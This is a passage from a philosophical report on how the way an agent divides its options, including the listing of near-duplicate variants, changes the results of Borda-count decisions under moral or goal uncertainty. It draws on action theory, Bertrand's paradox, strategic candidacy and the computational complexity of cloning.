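Measures, index weights and rules that ignore clones all limit the harm from a badly divided menu. A more ambitious answer is that only one menu is correct. Sophie would then have made a mistake either when she listed the switch twice or when she listed it once, and the Borda count would be safe to use as long as she got the list right. MacAskill and colleagues leave the matter open, since they allow options to be acts, plans or anything else that someone can choose and assess morally. Philosophers have long disagreed about what an agent's options are, mostly for reasons unrelated to voting, and their answers offer several candidates for the correct list.

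### One act under several descriptions

One dispute concerns how many things a person does at once. In Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man moves his arm up and down, works a pump, fills a house's tank with contaminated water and poisons the people who live there. Anscombe held that he performs one action with four descriptions. Donald Davidson took the same view of a man who flips a switch, lights a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. One argument for this coarse way of counting is that the man at the pump need do nothing beyond moving his arm to poison anyone.

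Alvin Goldman defended a finer way of counting in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). He held that an act is someone's having a certain property at a certain time, so different properties make different acts, and the man at the pump performs at least four. This helps make sense of why being in a hurry may explain why he pumps fast without explaining why he pumps, which is puzzling if pumping and pumping fast are the same act.

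Neither theory determines how many options an agent's menu should contain. The options on a menu must exclude one another, but the man performs all four of Goldman's acts together. Turning such acts into a menu requires combining those that go together into complete alternatives, which leads to the most specific acts.

The coarse theory does imply that an agent should not list the same act twice. If the commuter lists "the number 9" and "the 8:15", and these are the same bus, she has counted one act as two. But this rule doesn't merge the red bus with the blue one. Nor does it merge flicking Sophie's switch left with flicking it right, since these are different movements and even the coarse theory counts them as two possible acts.

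Counting acts also leaves open how to describe them. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, considers someone who finds a shrub on a Sunday and wonders whether to try a berry. If the berry is a blueberry, then eating a berry, eating a blueberry and eating a berry on a Sunday would all be the same act. But if the person thinks it might be a poisonous tutsan berry, "eat a blueberry" is the wrong way to describe the option, because it leaves out the risk. A goal of staying healthy might rank "eat a blueberry" above going hungry and "eat a berry from this shrub" below it.

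### The most specific acts

Moral philosophers came to the question through a puzzle that Lars Bergström raised in 1966. Suppose that an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. Someone can stay in or go for a walk, and on the walk they can talk or keep silent. Walking and talking would be best, staying in second best, and walking in silence worst. But if they went for a walk, they would keep silent. As Gustafsson explains in *Binary act consequentialism* (2024), whether staying in is right then depends on how the options are listed. If the list is "walk, stay in", they ought to stay in, but if it is "walk and talk, walk in silence, stay in", staying in is wrong.

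The usual solution is *maximalism*, which applies the test only to the most specific acts. Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, calls an option maximal if no other option entails it, except options that are equivalent in every relevant respect. Baking a pumpkin pie entails baking a pie, so "bake a pie" is not maximal. His main argument is that general acts owe their moral status to specific ones. For example, whether someone may brush their teeth depends on how they can do it, and they should not if the only brush has wire bristles. In decision theory, David Lewis similarly took the options to be the most detailed descriptions of a present action that the agent can control.

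Maximalism has another attraction for an agent with ordinal goals. When the options are fully specific plans, the agent never has to rank bundles of plans by any goal, so the conflict that Kannai and Peleg found does not arise.

Maximalists need a list that contains the right options, but they can ignore how many there are. Gustafsson points out that if one judges each act by the best outcome it could lead to, an act that is right on one list is right on every other list that includes it. Portmore can even allow an infinite list. For example, if someone can think of any number and will win a million dollars for thinking of one above 10, they have infinitely many maximal options, all equally good.

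For the Borda count, the number matters. Suppose the commuter gives 90% of the weight to arriving early and 10% to spending little, and that she passes some shops between the bus stop and her office. Stopping at any of them to buy something small would make her later and leave her with less money, though the trip would still cost less than the taxi. Each shop doubles the number of complete plans that begin with the bus. With three shops there are eight such plans, and the taxi beats the best of them by 640 to 620. With four there are 16, and going by bus without stopping beats the taxi by 1,420 to 1,280, even though she has no reason to enter the fourth shop. She has not added options artificially, because all these plans are maximal options.

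The number of maximal options also depends on the agent's control. Portmore imagines a golfer who can decide whether to tee off but slices the ball half the time whatever he tries. "Tee off without slicing" is therefore not one of his options. Schwarz discusses Richard Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman who can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways. A beginner with less control has fewer ways of firing but as many ways of going home. As the beginner improves, ways of firing make up a larger share of the options, but this is no reason to fire.

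Maximalists also disagree about what kinds of things belong on the list of options. Gustafsson (2014), in *Combinative consequentialism and the problem of act versions*, objects that two courses of action can contain the same acts but differ in when the agent forms an intention. Portmore adapts the case. You may agree to play a game in which you later take either a clear box containing $1,000 or both that box and an opaque one. The opaque box holds $1 if you already intended to take both when you agreed to play, and $1,000,001 if you did not. Taking both therefore gets you either $1,001 or $1,001,001. A list of acts has three entries: decline, take the clear box, and take both. Portmore responds by including intentions, which splits the last entry in two. He would also include beliefs and desires that respond to reasons. This answers the objection, but any attitude an agent could form while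 acting can now split an option.

In his 2024 paper, Gustafsson defends the opposite extreme, on which the only alternative to an act is not doing it. Every choice is then between two options, so the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote. But the result depends on what the agent would do instead. If the traveller is about to take the train and would otherwise take the bus, the train loses the vote. If she is about to take the bus and would otherwise fly, the bus loses, and if she is about to fly and would otherwise take the train, the plane loses.

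Gustafsson accepts that whether an act is right can depend on what the agent will do, but he replies that an agent who takes the best course open to them will do nothing wrong. That reply works when there is a best course, but the traveller has none. Her majorities form a cycle, so whatever she is about to do, she should do something else.

### The decisions open to the agent

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that an agent's options are the decisions it can make now. He imagines a hiker, Jane, who reaches a fast-flowing creek. She is able to ford it, and doing so has the highest expected utility of anything she can do, but she seriously doubts that she can get across. Hedden thinks it would be wrong to call her irrational for not trying. He concludes that an option must be something the agent can do and believes it can do, and that two agents with the same beliefs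 and desires must have the same options. Fording the creek is therefore not one of Jane's options, but he argues that deciding to ford it is, if she is able to make that decision.

Treating an agent's options as the decisions she can make seems to give a single list. Hedden notes that one can divide what an agent is able to do more or less finely, which leads to several lists. But he takes "she decides to take the bus" to mean that this is all she decides. Deciding to take the bus then excludes deciding to take the bus and sit upstairs, so both decisions can go on the list, along with every other decision she can make.

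The resulting list contains both vague and precise decisions, usually with many more precise ones. It also contains the inferior variants that caused trouble earlier. Hedden's example is Michael Bratman's view, on which someone can make any decision they don't believe would be ineffective. The commuter knows she could walk back anywhere from one to nine stops before boarding. Each is a decision open to her, and nine such decisions are enough to make the bus win.

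Schwarz objects that people can describe decisions in as many ways as they can describe acts. For example, a marksman adjusts his aim when the wind picks up. "He decides to hit the target" fits thousands of different choices he might be making, while "He decides to hold the rifle at these exact angles" fits only one, but he doesn't know the angles. Schwarz instead assigns each available decision a proposition that labels it without describing it.

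His solution is designed for expected utility, where extra options of equal value do no harm. If an agent used it to count options, the count would depend on how finely the agent can control its movements. Schwarz discusses a robot whose decision module sends commands to its motors. Suppose such a robot can either stay put or drive off in any direction, measured in whole degrees, so that it has one way to stay and 360 ways to leave. If engineers then let it steer in half degrees, it has 720 ways to leave, though its goals haven't changed.

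### The coarsest list that the goals allow

An agent could use its goals to decide which options to count separately. Starting from a list of specific options, it would keep two of them separate if at least one goal ranks one above the other, and merge them if every goal ranks them equally. If every goal ranks all the options, perhaps with ties, this gives exactly one list. The groups never overlap, because when two options tie under every goal, each goal also ranks them the same way against every other option. Adding detail to the starting list does not change the result once the list includes every distinction that affects some goal's ranking.

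The best argument for this list is that a difference that is irrelevant to all of an agent's goals gives the agent no reason to choose differently. Sophie would list her switch once, the commuter would list one bus regardless of colour, and nobody would need to choose a size or a distance.

However, a goal with very little weight can break a tie and abruptly change the list of options. Suppose Sophie moves one percentage point of her credence from utilitarianism to a variant under which flicking the switch to the left is slightly better than flicking it to the right. The two directions no longer tie under every theory, so she has to list them separately.

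| Option | Score with no preference for left | Score with 1% preferring left |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 60 |
| Flick the switch | 50 | – |
| Flick it left | – | 51 |
| Flick it right | – | 49 |
| Push the man | −90 | −160 |

She should flick the switch before the change but do nothing after it, even though doing nothing is the worst option under both the new theory and utilitarianism. An agent could set a minimum weight that a goal needs in order to separate options, but the same jump would then occur at that minimum.

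The method can also merge options that have little in common, such as tennis and hiking in Schoner's example, which tie on both of the person's goals. This is a mistake if, as Dummett thought, the number of options indicates how strong a preference is, because ranking something above two unrelated activities would count as ranking it above only one.

The table shows how each list treats exact duplicates, inferior variants and new possibilities. The last row adds a step that removes any option that every goal ranks below the same alternative.

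| List | Exact duplicates | Inferior variants | New possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry per act, however described | separate entries, but only one for two names of the same act | separate entries | a new entry for each new act |
| Most specific acts (also Goldman's acts, once combined) | separate entries | separate entries, multiplied by later choices | a new entry for each specific version |
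| Decisions open to the agent | separate entries if the agent can decide on each | separate entries if the agent can decide on each | a new entry once the agent can decide on it |
| Coarsest list that the goals allow | one entry | separate entries | a new entry unless it ties with an old one under every goal |
| The same list without dominated options | one entry | no entry | a new entry unless it ties with an old one or every goal ranks it below another |

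### Why merging and deleting are not enough

The list that merges ties and deletes dominated options is the only one in the table that deals with both exact duplicates and inferior variants. But the Borda count can still give a strange result on this list. Suppose someone with a free evening can stay at home (b) or go to a concert and sit at the front (a1), in the middle (a2) or at the back (a3). Some goals favour the concert. The others favour staying at home but differ on the best seat, because one group is about getting a good view and the other is about avoiding the loudspeakers.

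| Weight | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 40% | a1, a2, a3, b |
| 35% | b, a1, a2, a3 |
| 25% | b, a3, a2, a1 |

No two options tie under any goal, and no option is below another in all three rankings, so there is nothing to merge or delete. The Borda count scores each option by the number of options ranked below it, which gives a1 a score of 0.40 × 3 + 0.35 × 2 = 1.9 and b a score of 0.60 × 3 = 1.8, so a1, a seat at the front, wins. But b beats each seat by 60 to 40, and would win if the concert were a single option.

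The number of seating areas decides the result. With two areas, staying at home wins by 1.2 to 1.15. With three, the front wins, and each further area adds 0.15 to its lead, because the front beats that area by 75 to 25 while home beats that area by only 60 to 40. So whether this person goes out depends on whether they divide the hall into areas or rows. Both divisions are accurate, and every row matters to at least one goal.

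Assigning sizes to options only delays the change in outcome. If the concert and the evening at home each have size 1/2, and the rows share the concert's half equally, home wins with up to four rows, ties with the front row when there are five, and loses when there are six. Pluri-Borda and ranked pairs both choose home however many rows there are, but they do so because the rows form a clone set, not because they start from a better list of options.

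Each new row adds little evidence, because the rankings of the rows follow a simple pattern that makes it as predictable as a wasteful version of a project. This weakens the argument that the front row deserves to gain something because its win over the back could be evidence for it, as Nehring thought the bus's win over the tram was evidence for the bus.

### The same problem in probability

Probability theory has an older version of this difficulty. According to the *principle of indifference*, someone who has no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give them equal probabilities. If you know only that a friend came by bus or taxi, the taxi gets a probability of 1/2, but listing the red and blue buses separately lowers it to 1/3.

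Joseph Bertrand published a famous geometric example in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then draw a *chord*, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? He gave three answers:

- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and choose the other end at random on the circle. The chord is longer if its other end lands on the third of the circle opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.
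- Fix the chord's direction and choose its distance from the centre at random. The chord is longer if it passes within half a radius of the centre, so the probability is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer if its midpoint lies in a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats some set of possibilities as equally likely. An agent that has to assign sizes to its options faces the same choice of which set to use, and in Sophie's case, whether she should flick the switch depends on those sizes.

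The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's problem has a definite answer. The question doesn't mention the size or position of the circle, so the answer should stay the same if someone shrinks the circle or moves it slightly. Only the second method passes this test, so the probability is 1/2. Jaynes thought someone who knows nothing about a problem should treat two versions of it alike when they contain the same information, instead of looking for equally likely cases on a list.

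Symmetry is less helpful with options. If Sophie swaps the left and right directions of the switch, nothing that matters to her theories changes, so she could give both the same size. But these are exact duplicates, so only their combined size matters. No swap between the switch and pushing the man leaves her theories' rankings unchanged, so symmetry doesn't determine the relative sizes of those two options. Symmetry can settle sizes in special cases, such as Saari's group of three voters, where all three options would get the same size.

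In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller (2004) define representation independence as the requirement that a method's conclusions not depend on how someone describes the situation. They show that this requirement conflicts with many standard *default conclusions*, which are conclusions that go beyond what the evidence entails.

A method leads to a contradiction if it always gives the same probability p to any possibility you know nothing about, however you divide the possibilities. Suppose you divide the ways your friend might have travelled into bus, taxi and anything else. Each gets p, and the probabilities must sum to 1, so p is 1/3. But if you divide them into bus, taxi, walking and anything else, p must be 1/4. To avoid the contradiction, the method must either give up the fixed probability or let probabilities depend on how the possibilities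 are divided. Halpern and Koller propose a compromise in which conclusions have to stay the same under some changes of description but not all.

Voting rules involve a similar trade-off. Independence of clones is also a limited requirement. A rule that meets it, such as ranked pairs, can't use the number of clones as a sign of how strong a preference is. An agent that thinks this number is informative has to let the result depend on how its options are described, and so has to defend a particular description.

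The parallel is limited because evidence can correct a probability but not the size assigned to an option. Someone who drops straws on a circle many times can check how often they form long chords, and can give up the principle of indifference once there is enough data. No experiment could show that pushing the man has a size of 30% instead of 25%. Sophie could measure how often people in her position push someone, but, as Tarsney's objection to measures suggests, that frequency has no bearing on what she should do.

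Goals are easier to divide than options because an agent's credences give each goal a weight. If Sophie splits utilitarianism into two versions that rank her options the same way, the versions share its 40% credence and her decision stays the same. MacAskill and colleagues criticise the rule of following only one's favourite theory, partly because its result depends on how one divides the theories. The Borda count avoids that problem for theories, but an agent has nothing comparable to credence for deciding how much each option should count when other options are compared with it.

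Even if options are given the correct sizes, dividing them further can change which one wins. In the concert example, the rows' sizes add up correctly, but dividing the hall further can still make the front row win. Correct probabilities prevent this problem for chords, because the probability of a long chord is the sum of the probabilities of its parts, however it is divided. But an agent can more easily avoid the question of which sizes are correct, because it can use ranked pairs to choose without giving its options any sizes, while someone betting on the chord's length needs a probability for it.

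## Who draws up the list of options, and what they can gain

If no single list of options is correct, whoever writes the list can influence the result. This is a practical weakness only if somebody can exploit it. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar worry about the Borda count, that voters can gain by misreporting their rankings. In the example of the manager who would hire applicant C, the first of his three views ranks A above B above C. A voter with this ranking could claim to rank B above A. B would then win, and the voter prefers B to C.

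One reply is that theories are not agents and cannot conceal their rankings, so a manager who pretends that a theory ranks the applicants differently deceives only himself.

This answers the worry about false rankings, but the manager also draws up the list of options. Suppose he adds the option of hiring A after a pointless week's delay, which all three views rank just below hiring A at once. Before the addition, C scored 20, A scored 0 and B scored −20. The new option raises A's score by 100 and C's by only 40, so A now beats C by 100 to 60.

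Lengthening the menu achieves more than any lie could, because the first view already ranks A first and C last, and no false ranking of the three applicants could help A against C. Lengthening the menu is also harder to detect. Someone who compared the stated rankings with the theories would notice a lie, but every entry on the longer menu is a real option in its correct place.

Even if theories are not agents, something has to propose the options. It might be the agent as a whole, a part of it that favours one goal, or an outsider.

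### A planner that favours one goal

People often think of options in one frame of mind and judge them in another. The commuter, for example, might come up with most of her travel options while thinking about saving money. Groups can also divide the work of proposing and judging options. Elkind and colleagues mention Ephrati and Rosenschein's proposal that software agents vote on a joint plan, and note that such agents could easily produce minor variations of a plan.

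With two plans, a and b, one can calculate how much a biased planner gains. Let p be the share of the weight that prefers a. Suppose the menu has N versions of a and M versions of b, and that every component agrees on the order of the versions within each plan. The scores are

best version of a: (N − 1) + M(2p − 1)

best version of b: (M − 1) + N(1 − 2p).

Subtracting the second from the first and simplifying shows that a wins exactly when

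p + N/(N + M) > 1.

A plan therefore wins if its share of the weight and its share of the menu add up to more than 100%. If the goals that favor the bus have only 10% of the weight, versions of the bus must fill more than 90% of the menu. This is why the commuter needed ten bus entries against one taxi.

If a second planner favours the taxi and adds versions at the same rate, each plan makes up half the menu, and the taxi wins. A biased planner therefore gains by adding versions faster than its rivals. It can do this unintentionally, because a planner with more ideas about buses will fill the menu with them, much as a language model can fill a sample with paraphrases of one answer.

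### An outsider who supplies options

Outsiders have deliberately added options to elections. Elkind and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report about a Republican operative who recruited drifters and homeless people to run as Green Party candidates. He freely admitted that they might draw votes from the Democrats.

An outsider usually knows less about the agent's goals than the agent does, but cloning requires little knowledge. Elkind and colleagues point out that a campaign manager who introduces a new candidate must either pay to find out how voters will rank that candidate or risk a surprise. Clones are more predictable, so a travel company that wants to sell bus tickets only needs to know that its customers dislike delay and expense.

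Clones are also easy to create when the options are not people. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* gives two examples. When an organisation votes on drafts of its guiding principles, anyone can submit a near-copy of an existing draft. In public rankings of language models, a developer can enter a second, slightly altered version of a model.

An outsider can still change the outcome by adding real possibilities, such as a second switch for Sophie, even when a measure gives each option a size. Gustafsson (2022) makes this objection to variance voting in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. He argues that adding a duplicate should not affect what a conscientious person does, but that it still can under a measure, because the original and the duplicate together are larger than the original was alone.

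Changing the voting rule does not remove every opportunity either. Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton proved a general result about this in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (2001). In its basic form, the theorem makes these assumptions:

- There are at least three candidates, none of whom votes.
- Each candidate most wants to win, but may rank the other candidates in any order.
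- Voters have strict rankings, and any combination of rankings is possible.
- The rule picks one winner, using only the voters' rankings of the candidates who stand.
- If every voter ranks the same standing candidate first, that candidate wins.

By the theorem, under any such rule except a dictatorship, a losing candidate can sometimes get a result they prefer by withdrawing. If a loser z could change the winner from x to y by withdrawing, z would have a reason to do so whenever they preferred y to x. A rule therefore removes this incentive in every case only if a loser's withdrawal never changes the winner. No rule that follows the majority whenever two candidates remain can guarantee this, because majority preferences can form a cycle.

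The people who supply an agent's options have their own preferences about which one it chooses. For example, a railway might withdraw a service that nobody would choose, because offering it makes travellers prefer the bus to another train. The theorem does not show how often such opportunities arise, or whether the supplier would recognise them.

The theorem also depends on letting candidates rank one another in any order. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* considers candidates whose preferences follow the clone structure, so that they care about their own clones winning. Under a rule that is independent of clones, such a candidate never gains by staying out of the race. This assumption fits a party that does not mind which of its members wins, but not an operative who adds candidates to one party to help another.

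### An agent that redescribes its own choices

It is less clear what the agent as a whole could gain. Suppose padding the list of options changes the winner from a taxi to a bus. That helps the goal of spending little but hurts the goal of arriving early. Apart from the vote itself, the agent has no interest beyond its goals that would make this change a gain.

The following argument suggests that the vote cannot decide whether to redescribe the menu, even though redescribing it is an action available to the agent. This argument does not appear in any of the works discussed so far, so it is a proposal rather than an established result.

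On Sophie's short menu, flicking the switch wins with 50 points, against 40 for doing nothing. She notices that doing nothing would win if she listed the two directions of the switch separately. She could therefore plan to "list the switch twice, then do nothing", which is a variant of doing nothing. Suppose all three theories rank this plan just below doing nothing immediately, because it wastes a moment's thought. If she adds the plan to the short menu, doing nothing gains 100 points and flicking the switch loses 20. Doing nothing then wins by 140 to 30, even though she hasn't yet listed the switch twice. If the extra thought made no difference to the theories' rankings, the plan would be an exact duplicate of doing nothing, which would still win, by 40 to 30.

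The reverse can happen on the longer menu, where doing nothing has 60 points and each direction of the switch has 50. "Treat the two directions as one, then flick the switch" is a variant of flicking the switch. If every theory ranks this plan just below flicking the switch at once, adding it gives each direction another 100 points and doing nothing another 20. Flicking the switch then wins by 150 to 80. (If the plan were an exact duplicate, doing nothing would still win, by 80 to 50.)

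Each menu's result can therefore change when Sophie lists the plan of moving to the other menu. She must decide whether to list such plans, and she could put that to a vote too. If she starts from the short menu, she will do nothing if she includes the plan and flick the switch if she excludes it. Theories with 60% of the weight prefer doing nothing, so "include" wins. But if she adds the option of excluding the plan after a short delay, "exclude" wins by 80 to 40. However many votes she adds, at least one menu must be chosen without a vote.

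A defender of the Borda count can reply that Sophie has no reason to redescribe anything. Doing nothing loses on the short menu, so a plan that also ends in doing nothing, and that no theory ranks higher, should lose too. She should treat writing the menu as part of deciding, not as one of the acts she is choosing between. Every method of deciding needs a starting point that it does not supply. Someone who revises their beliefs in light of evidence, for example, must have some beliefs to begin with.

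This reply is persuasive about exploitation, because an agent that judges redescription by its present menu will not redescribe its options to get a different result. But the same reasoning would keep an agent on whichever menu it started with. If Sophie had started with the longer one, she would have had no reason to merge the two directions, and would have let the five workers die. She also needs a reason to exclude plans about the menu from the menu itself. Such a reason is hard to find on Hedden's view that options are decisions, because she can decide to redescribe her options.

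A similar difficulty arises when people vote on how to vote. Semih Koray called a voting rule self-selective if it would choose itself when voters used it to pick a rule, judging each rule by the results it produces. According to Elkind and colleagues, he found that only dictatorial rules always pass this test. Koray and Slinko avoided this result by requiring a rule to choose itself only from among reasonable rules, but that requires a standard for which rules are reasonable.

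Sophie could also avoid the problem by using ranked pairs, under which doing nothing wins whether or not she lists her plans for redescribing the menu.

### Choices that come one after another

An outsider can also control the order in which options arrive, as with the offers that led the traveller to keep swapping tickets until she held a worse one. Gustafsson thinks Arif Ahmed's defence of agents with circular preferences fails if the agent thinks even slightly ahead, reasoning backwards from the last offer.

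He also gives a case with no offers and no duplicates. An agent has 50% credence in each of two theories. It is about to read an argument that will raise its credence in one of them to, say, 60%, but it does not know which. It will then choose between a bold act and a safe one. The bold act's value under each theory depends on which theory the argument favours.

| Argument favours | Act | Value on first theory | Value on second theory |
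|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | bold | 5 | 1 |
| First theory | safe | 4 | 4 |
| Second theory | bold | 1 | 5 |
| Second theory | safe | 4 | 4 |

With only two options, the Borda count follows the theory with more weight, so the agent will be bold whatever it reads. But if the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it. By that theory's standard, always being bold has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always being safe has a value of 4. The same holds for the second theory, so the agent follows a plan that both theories rank below always being safe. This happens whenever the argument shifts the agent's credence by less than 25 percentage points. Gustafsson also gives a more complicated case in which the stakes do not depend on what the agent learns.

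The same calculation applies to variance voting, to following the most probable theory, and to ranked pairs, which follows the majority when there are two options.

Gustafsson assumes that the theories specify distances between outcomes. A goal that only ranks outcomes might not determine how a certain 4 compares with a gamble between 5 and 1, so his argument applies to the goals in this report only if they also rank plans with uncertain outcomes.

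For those goals, the result depends on which options are listed. If the agent votes on acts, the bold act wins under the Borda rule. Suppose instead that the agent votes before reading the argument, and chooses among four complete plans: always bold, always safe, and the two mixed plans. Always being safe then ranks second on both theories and wins with a Borda score of 100, against 0 for each mixed plan and −100 for always being bold.

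Gustafsson doesn't think committing to a plan solves the problem. When the agent acts, it would have to ignore moral evidence received since making the plan, and what it should do would depend on options it can no longer reach. He suggests the best approach may be to adopt fixed exchange rates between the theories' values, even if they are partly arbitrary, and maximise expected value. But an agent cannot set exchange rates between goals that only rank options.

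### How hard it is to find the right additions

Cloning might not matter if useful sets of clones were too difficult to find. Elkind and colleagues studied how the computing time needed to find them grows with the size of the election. They call a problem easy if some method solves every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. Nobody knows such a method for *NP-hard* problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

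The table shows their results when every additional clone has the same cost and the manager has a limited budget. Under plurality with runoff, the two candidates with the most first-place votes face each other in a second round. The minmax rule picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest.

| Rule | Cloning that works for some order of the clones | Cloning that works for every order |
|---|---|---|
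| Plurality | easy | impossible |
| Plurality with runoff | easy | impossible |
| Minmax | easy | impossible |
| Veto | easy | easy |
| Borda | easy | unknown |
| k-approval, for k of 2 or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Copeland | NP-hard | NP-hard |

For the Borda count, cloning the preferred option is the cheapest method when the manager can choose the order of the clones. Finding the cheapest method becomes NP-hard if some options cost more to clone than others, because the manager may have to clone options that voters rank between the preferred option and its rivals. Each of these clones helps against only some rivals, so the manager must find a set that is within budget and deals with all of them. Elkind and colleagues show that this is at least as hard as exact cover by 3-sets, the problem of choosing groups of three that together contain every item in a set exactly once.

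NP-hardness gives an agent little protection. It means that no known method is fast in every case, but many cases may still be quick to solve. With a handful of goals and options, someone can try all the combinations. A manipulator also doesn't need to find the smallest change that works. The commuter can add one stop after another until the bus wins.

The cases used to prove hardness can also be unusual. Elkind and colleagues compare cloning with a problem in which a manager chooses new candidates from a given pool. That problem is NP-hard for every rule in the table, but they note that this can be proved with contrived cases, because the new candidates may appear anywhere in the rankings. They also cite other researchers' work showing that many problems of this kind become easy when preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less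 the further they are from a favourite in either direction. The traveller's goals are single-peaked if each has an ideal time to leave for the station.

For the minmax rule, luck is a greater obstacle than computation. The manager has to clone a stronger rival so that each clone loses badly to another clone. Elkind and colleagues tested how often this happens when five voters rank the clones at random. The clones weakened one another as much as possible in only one of a million trials with 20 clones, and in three of a million with 50. With seven voters, it never happened. But an agent that designs its own variants can choose their features with its goals in mind, so it doesn't have to rely on random rankings.

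### Rules for writing the menu

An agent could instead restrict how options get onto the list. It might fix the list in advance, have one part of itself propose options and another choose among them, or penalize each addition.

A fixed list can limit which options the agent may choose, or it can serve only as a reference for scoring options. Limiting the choice prevents padding, but it also prevents the agent from acting on a better idea it has later. If the agent uses the list only for scoring, like the reference list suggested earlier, it can still consider new options. The theorem about candidates who withdraw also doesn't apply in that case, because the score uses rankings of options that may not be available.

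But options the agent cannot take would then affect its choice, which Gustafsson considers implausible. Listing every possible option to avoid a biased selection requires assigning them sizes, because there are infinitely many of them. In their paper on normalisation, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord take the sizes from the agent's original credences, before any evidence. Gustafsson doubts that past credences should determine what a conscientious person does now. Whoever writes the list can also still pad it. An agent that expects to commute every day has as much to gain from padding a permanent list as from padding today's options. To remove that incentive, the agent would need to write the list before knowing which choices the list would affect.

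Separating the planner from the chooser removes one motive for padding the list if the planner has no stake in the result. But the planner needs to know something about the goals to find good plans, and that knowledge also lets it find inferior variants. A planner that knows nothing about the goals cannot choose additions to influence the result, but it may still list ten bus routes and one taxi by chance.

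The agent could give each goal its own planner and a share of the menu equal to the goal's weight. Suppose two plans compete and each planner lists versions of the one its goal prefers. The condition for a to win then becomes p + p > 1, so the plan with more than half the weight wins. This resembles the pluri-Borda rule, which weights comparisons by first choices. But the number of good plans a goal can suggest isn't proportional to its weight. A goal with 1% of the weight may have several plans that all the other goals would welcome, but room to list only one. A planner could also use its place for an unrelated option that creates a majority cycle helpful to its goal, because the share limits only the number of options it lists.

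A penalty for each added option works best against padding on behalf of weakly supported goals, because they need more additions to win. With one taxi option on the menu, a planner that favors the bus must add nine inferior bus variants to make the bus win if 10% of the weight prefers it, but 99 if only 1% does. The penalty must apply to every entry, because if it applies only to the first version of a plan, the planner can add the rest without penalty.

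An outsider can be charged money for adding variants, though a company with enough at stake will pay. A planner inside the agent could instead lose some of its goal's weight. Suppose each added variant moves one percentage point from the goal that favours the bus to the goal that favours the taxi. The bus can then win only if its goal starts with more than 18% of the weight, so at 10% no number of variants is enough. At 19%, adding eight variants leaves the goal with 11%, and the bus wins by 722 to 702.

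Reducing a goal's weight for each option added on its behalf also discourages useful suggestions, since the reduction is the same whether a planner suggests a new route or a pointless detour. And it changes the weights for a reason unrelated to how much the goals matter. For example, someone's credence in a moral theory should not fall because they have thought of another way to follow it.
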